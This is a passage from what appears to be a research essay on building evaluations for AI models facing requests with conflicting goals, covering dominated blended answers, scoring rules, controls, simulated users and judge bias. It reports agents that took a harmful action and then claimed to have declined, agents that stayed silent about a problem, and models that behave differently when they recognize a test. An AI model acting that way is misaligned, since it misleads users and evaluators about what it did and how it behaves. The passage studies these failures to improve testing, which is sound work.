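The shop owner's request, "Let customers delete their accounts," can serve as a task. The test author writes three versions:

1. The *open* version is the original request.
2. The *erasure* version adds "and remove everything we hold about them the same day."
3. The *closure* version adds "but keep the data, so they can reopen the account years later and find their old orders."

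The author also writes separate checks for each goal. After a deletion, the erasure checks search the shop's database for the customer's name, address and orders. The closure checks try to reopen the account and load the old orders. Before testing any model, the author should build a good solution for each goal and run both sets of checks on both solutions. If one solution passes both sets, the goals are compatible and the task can't show how a model handles a conflict.

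The two specific versions show whether the model can do each job at all. A model that fails the erasure version may also fail the open version because it lacks the skill.

*Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* uses this three-part design for database questions. One question asks for the average daily rental price of two films, which cost $6 for two days and $6 for six days. Averaging the films' daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average duration gives $1.50. A blend such as $1.75 would be wrong under both readings. When asked directly, the four models could compute 72% to 94% of the readings they had missed on the open request, so lack of skill explained few of the misses. Good request sets are hard to write. After reading the 307 that passed automatic checks, the researchers rejected 75.

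Code can't check everything about a document such as the audit report, so a person or another model has to judge it. Each judge should see one response and one goal, for example "The reader wants a single page to hand out at a meeting." A judge who knows both goals might reward a response just for trying to cover them.

### Why an average score hides the failure

Suppose a design scores 1 if it gives the shop owner everything she wanted and 0 if it is useless to her.

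| Design | Score if she wants erasure | Score if she wants closure | Average | Lower score | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete erasure | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| Complete closure | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| Erases personal details, but customers can reclaim old orders with a code | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Erases everything after 30 days, and customers can return until then | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Yes |
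| Half-erased account that nobody can reopen | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |

The first three designs have the same average, although two are commitments and one is a compromise. Averaging over many tasks loses even more information. An agent that scores 0.8 under both goals on half its tasks and 0.2 under both on the rest also averages 0.5, even though half its responses are dominated.

A fair coin toss between complete erasure and complete closure scores 0.5 under each goal, so it beats the half-erased account. It doesn't beat the 30-day design, but an uneven lottery does. If a lottery picks erasure with probability q and closure otherwise, it averages q for an owner who wants erasure and 1 − q for one who wants closure. It beats a design with scores x and y under both goals when q is above x and 1 − q is above y. Such a q exists exactly when

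x + y < 1.

For the 30-day design, the sum is 0.8, and a lottery with q = 0.7 scores 0.7 and 0.3.

This formula compares each response with perfect commitments, which the model may be unable to produce. A fairer comparison uses the model's own work on the two specific versions. If its erasure designs average u and its closure designs average v, and each is useless for the other goal, a response is dominated when

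x/u + y/v < 1.

If u and v are both 0.4, the half-erased account gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is no worse than a coin toss between the model's own commitments. Committing won't help that model much until its skill improves.

The scores must also reflect how useful a result is to the user. Suppose each goal's score is the share of its checks that pass. If the half-erased account passed half the checks for each goal, it would score 0.5 on both, and the failure would go undetected. But a database that still holds customers' home addresses is of little use to an owner who promised to erase their data. All-or-nothing scoring would give the account 0 on both goals and reveal the failure.

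### Three measures

The first measure is the share of dominated responses. This share also includes responses that aren't compromises, such as a careless attempt at erasure that scores 0.7 and 0. Someone therefore has to read the dominated responses and separate the compromises from vague replies and poor work.

The second measure is the *worst-goal score*, the lower of a response's two scores. It shows which users a commitment would fail completely. But it can't replace the first measure, because it ranks the half-erased account (0.2) above complete erasure (0).

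The third measure is final success after the user has answered any questions, minus a penalty for each question. The tester runs the open version once with a user who wants erasure and once with a user who wants closure, and scores each final design only under that user's goal. If the penalty is 0.1 per question, an agent that asks one good question and then builds the right design scores 0.9. An agent that asks one useless question and then builds complete erasure for both users averages 0.4, less than the 0.5 it would get without asking.

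### Controls

The test needs control tasks where a compromise is the right answer, because otherwise a model could do well by never compromising. If people who want a handout and people who want the full record both rate a four-page report at 0.75, the two ratings add up to 1.5, and a model that always picks one side should lose points. The test's author should collect such ratings before running the test.

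A model could also do well by always asking, so the test needs clear tasks on which asking counts as an error. The erasure and closure versions can serve this purpose. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 263 such pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other task differs in a single detail of the instruction, the environment or the tools that makes acting wrong, so the agent should decline or ask.

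An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always declines therefore scores 0%. An agent that ignores the task and acts with probability r passes r(1 − r) of the pairs, which is at most 25%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models available by spring 2026, passing 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. Gemini was right on 90.5% of the tasks that called for action and 65.4% of the others, while Claude scored 76.5% and 79.0%, so two models with nearly the same pass rate can have opposite tendencies. No model passed more than 53.3% of the pairs where the changed detail made the requested action ambiguous.

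Liu and colleagues check an agent's actions separately from its report. In 17.8% of the runs where it should have held back, the agent took no harmful action but never told the user about the problem. In 2.6%, it took the harmful action and then claimed to have declined. A test of the shop task needs the same two checks, because an agent might erase the accounts and then write that it is waiting for confirmation.

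Their benchmark includes a control for unnecessary questions, but it can't detect actions that blend incompatible goals. It doesn't score a second goal, so it would count half-erasing an account simply as acting. It also ends when the agent asks a question, so it doesn't show whether the agent would use the answer well.

### Repeated runs

Suppose an agent handles the open request 20 times. If it builds complete erasure ten times and complete closure ten times, it averages 0.5 on both erasure and closure. An agent that builds the design with the reclaim code every time has the same averages. The author can distinguish the two agents by plotting each response's erasure score against its closure score. Switching between goals produces clusters near (1, 0) and (0, 1), while blending produces points in between.

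Rare blends take more runs to detect. If an agent blends 10% of the time, the chance of seeing no blends is 12% in 20 runs and 4% in 30.

An agent's average score can stay stable even when its results on individual tasks change between runs. Liu and colleagues ran their benchmark three times with the model Kimi K2.5, set to generate text with as little randomness as possible. The overall score varied by only 3.3 percentage points, but the result changed on 37.3% of the tasks where the agent should have held back.

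### Counting modes in demonstrations

A test of a robot trained on demonstrations should start by checking that the data contain a conflict, because without one, a policy that averages actions can pass. The mode-counting method of Datres and colleagues checks this by comparing the movements that followed similar moments in different demonstrations. It fits a combination of bell curves to those movements, groups them by the peaks of the combined curve, ignores groups with less than 2.5% of the data, and counts the rest.

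The count depends on how many movements ahead the software analyzes. In the tissue-grasping data, the average was 2.27 modes over the next 30 movements but only 1.47 over the next 10, probably because the two ways of grasping begin alike. A test that covers only the first few movements can therefore miss a conflict. The method also doesn't yet work for image-only data.

### Searching for failures automatically

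Testers who write every case by hand will mainly find the failures they expect. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, had software search for failures of Javdani and colleagues' robot arm in simulation. The software sorted cases into a grid by the distance between the objects and by how far the simulated user's steering strayed from a straight line. In each cell, it kept the case in which the arm took longest to reach the right object. It then made small random changes to stored cases and kept any new case that was slower than the one in its cell or filled an empty cell. After 10,000 simulations with two objects, it had filled 63% of the grid, compared with 48% for random sampling.

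Some failures were predictable, such as the arm going to the wrong object when the steering was erratic, but others surprised the researchers. When one object stood directly behind the other and the user steered almost perfectly toward the far one, the arm stopped at the near one and stayed there. The program's cost function decreased near any object, which made the software overestimate the probability that the user wanted the near one. Removing that decrease fixed the problem. The simulated user also pushed more gently near the end of each stretch of the path, and a real user could have freed the arm by pushing at full strength.

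Fontaine and Nikolaidis also searched for failures of linear blending. They found collisions in which the user's and the robot's inputs would each have avoided an obstacle, but on opposite sides, as Trautman had predicted. They reproduced some of the failures on a real arm with a joystick.

Software could run a similar search for blends in written work. One axis of the grid could be how far apart the two goals are, and the other could be how strongly the request favors one of them. In each cell, the software would keep the request that produced the most dominated responses, then reword it slightly. People would have to remove requests that no user would write, because a search for failures tends to find strange requests.

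### Checking that behavior changes when it should

The decision rule for choosing between committing and asking predicts how an assistant's behavior should change when one condition changes. The manager's request to shorten the audit report can serve as a test case. As before, p is the probability that she wants the handout, L is the loss from delivering the wrong version, and c is the loss from asking a question.

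| Situation | p | L | c | Expected score for committing | Expected score for asking | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong clue, draft for her to check, easy to reach | 95% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | Commit |
| Weaker clue | 80% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Ask |
| Strong clue, but the report goes straight to the board | 95% | 4 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.9 | Ask |
| The same, but she is busy | 95% | 4 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.7 | Commit |

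To estimate p, the author can show the message to 100 people who do similar work and count how many think she wants the handout. Estimates of L and c will be rougher, so the test should check whether the assistant asks more or less often after each change, rather than whether it switches at an exact threshold.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried part of this with simulated users. In one condition the conversation ended with the assistant's answer, and in another the user could easily correct it. Their system estimates whether a question is worth asking, and it often calculated no advantage to asking when the user could correct the answer. Ordinary reasoning models didn't adapt well, and they asked fewer questions as the researchers increased their reasoning effort.

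Liu and colleagues' results suggest that stakes have little effect on some models. Agents declined or asked in 63.0% of cases where acting would have changed something, such as sending an email, and in 62.0% of cases that only called for a report. But the two groups contained different tasks, and not every change does harm. A stronger test would vary only the stakes of a single request.

### Parts that researchers have tried

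| Part of the test | Status |
|---|---|
| One open request and a specific request for each reading | Tried on database questions in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* |
| Pairs of tasks that penalize both acting and asking at the wrong time | Tried by Liu and colleagues |
| Changing whether users can correct an answer | Tried with simulated users by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues |
| Counting modes in the training data | Tried on robot demonstrations by Datres and colleagues |
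| Automatic search for failures | Tried on a robot arm by Fontaine and Nikolaidis |
| Counting an assistant's dominated responses, using its own commitments for comparison | Proposal |
| Changing probability, stakes and the cost of asking one at a time in the same request | Proposal |
| Automatic search for requests that produce blends | Proposal |

### Simulated users who answer too well

Most tests with clarifying questions use a language model as the user, which makes the agent's job easier. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested one agent on the same 165 customer-service tasks with 451 people and 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users gave more details at the start and rarely complained. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared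 with 29% of people's. A simulated shop owner might mention the old orders before the agent asks.

The choice of simulator also affects the results. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. Simulation also made some tasks look harder than they were. On tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. Chance may account for some of that gap, because a task with a true success rate of 20% produces five failures in a row about a third of the time.

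Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to check the conclusions. In the shop task, the simulated owner should answer only the question the agent asks, and sometimes misunderstand it or not know the answer. These instructions need to be checked against real conversations, because when Zhou and colleagues told one simulator to behave more like a person, some of its habits improved but its overall similarity to people fell.

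### Judges who favor long answers

A response that covers two goals is usually longer than one that covers a single goal, so judges who favor length may overrate blends. If a blend deserves 0.4 under each goal and a judge adds 0.15 to each score because the response is long, the total rises from 0.8 to 1.1 and the blend no longer looks dominated.

The evidence that AI judges favor longer answers is mixed. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges picked the longer summary in about 74% of the pairs where they had a preference, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The longer summaries may have been more complete. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated the two explanations by padding some answers and cutting others short. Three of the five judges tended to prefer padded answers, while Claude slightly preferred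 the originals. But *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, and cautions that other tasks and instructions may give different results.

An author can test the judges by adding filler to a complete handout and a complete record. If the scores rise, the judges are rewarding length. The author should also try more than one judge. When Liu and colleagues tried two other judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score changed from 59.4% to 55.1% with one and 64.2% with the other.

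### Goals the author didn't list

A response that looks dominated may suit a goal that isn't on the list. The design that erases accounts after 30 days scores poorly for both erasure and closure, but it would be ideal for an owner who wants to protect customers who delete their accounts by accident.

Some benchmarks leave out valid readings. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* examined 79 questions from BIRD, a popular database benchmark, that had two valid readings but only one accepted answer. Accepting both answers raised the accuracy of four models from 25% to 57%. In the customer-service tasks, people rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check as successful. Some of these judgments may have been wrong, since a customer can't see whether the agent changed the right record.

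Before counting a response as dominated, the author should show it to people who haven't seen the list of goals and ask what it would be good for. If several name the same plausible goal, the author should add it to the list and rescore all the responses.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may detect a planted ambiguity in a request and ask for clarification more often than it would in ordinary use. This won't show in its test scores alone. The test designer can take the wording from real requests, mix the test tasks with ordinary ones, and compare how often the model asks in the test and in similar real conversations. If it asks 60% of the time in the test but 10% in real use, the test doesn't predict what users will get, even if the model didn't recognize it as a test.

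A model may also have seen the tasks during training. Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o as their agent partly because it came out a month before their benchmark. Liu and colleagues' software can generate new tasks for each round of testing. Someone who writes tasks by hand can keep some private and check whether models do worse on those than on the published ones.
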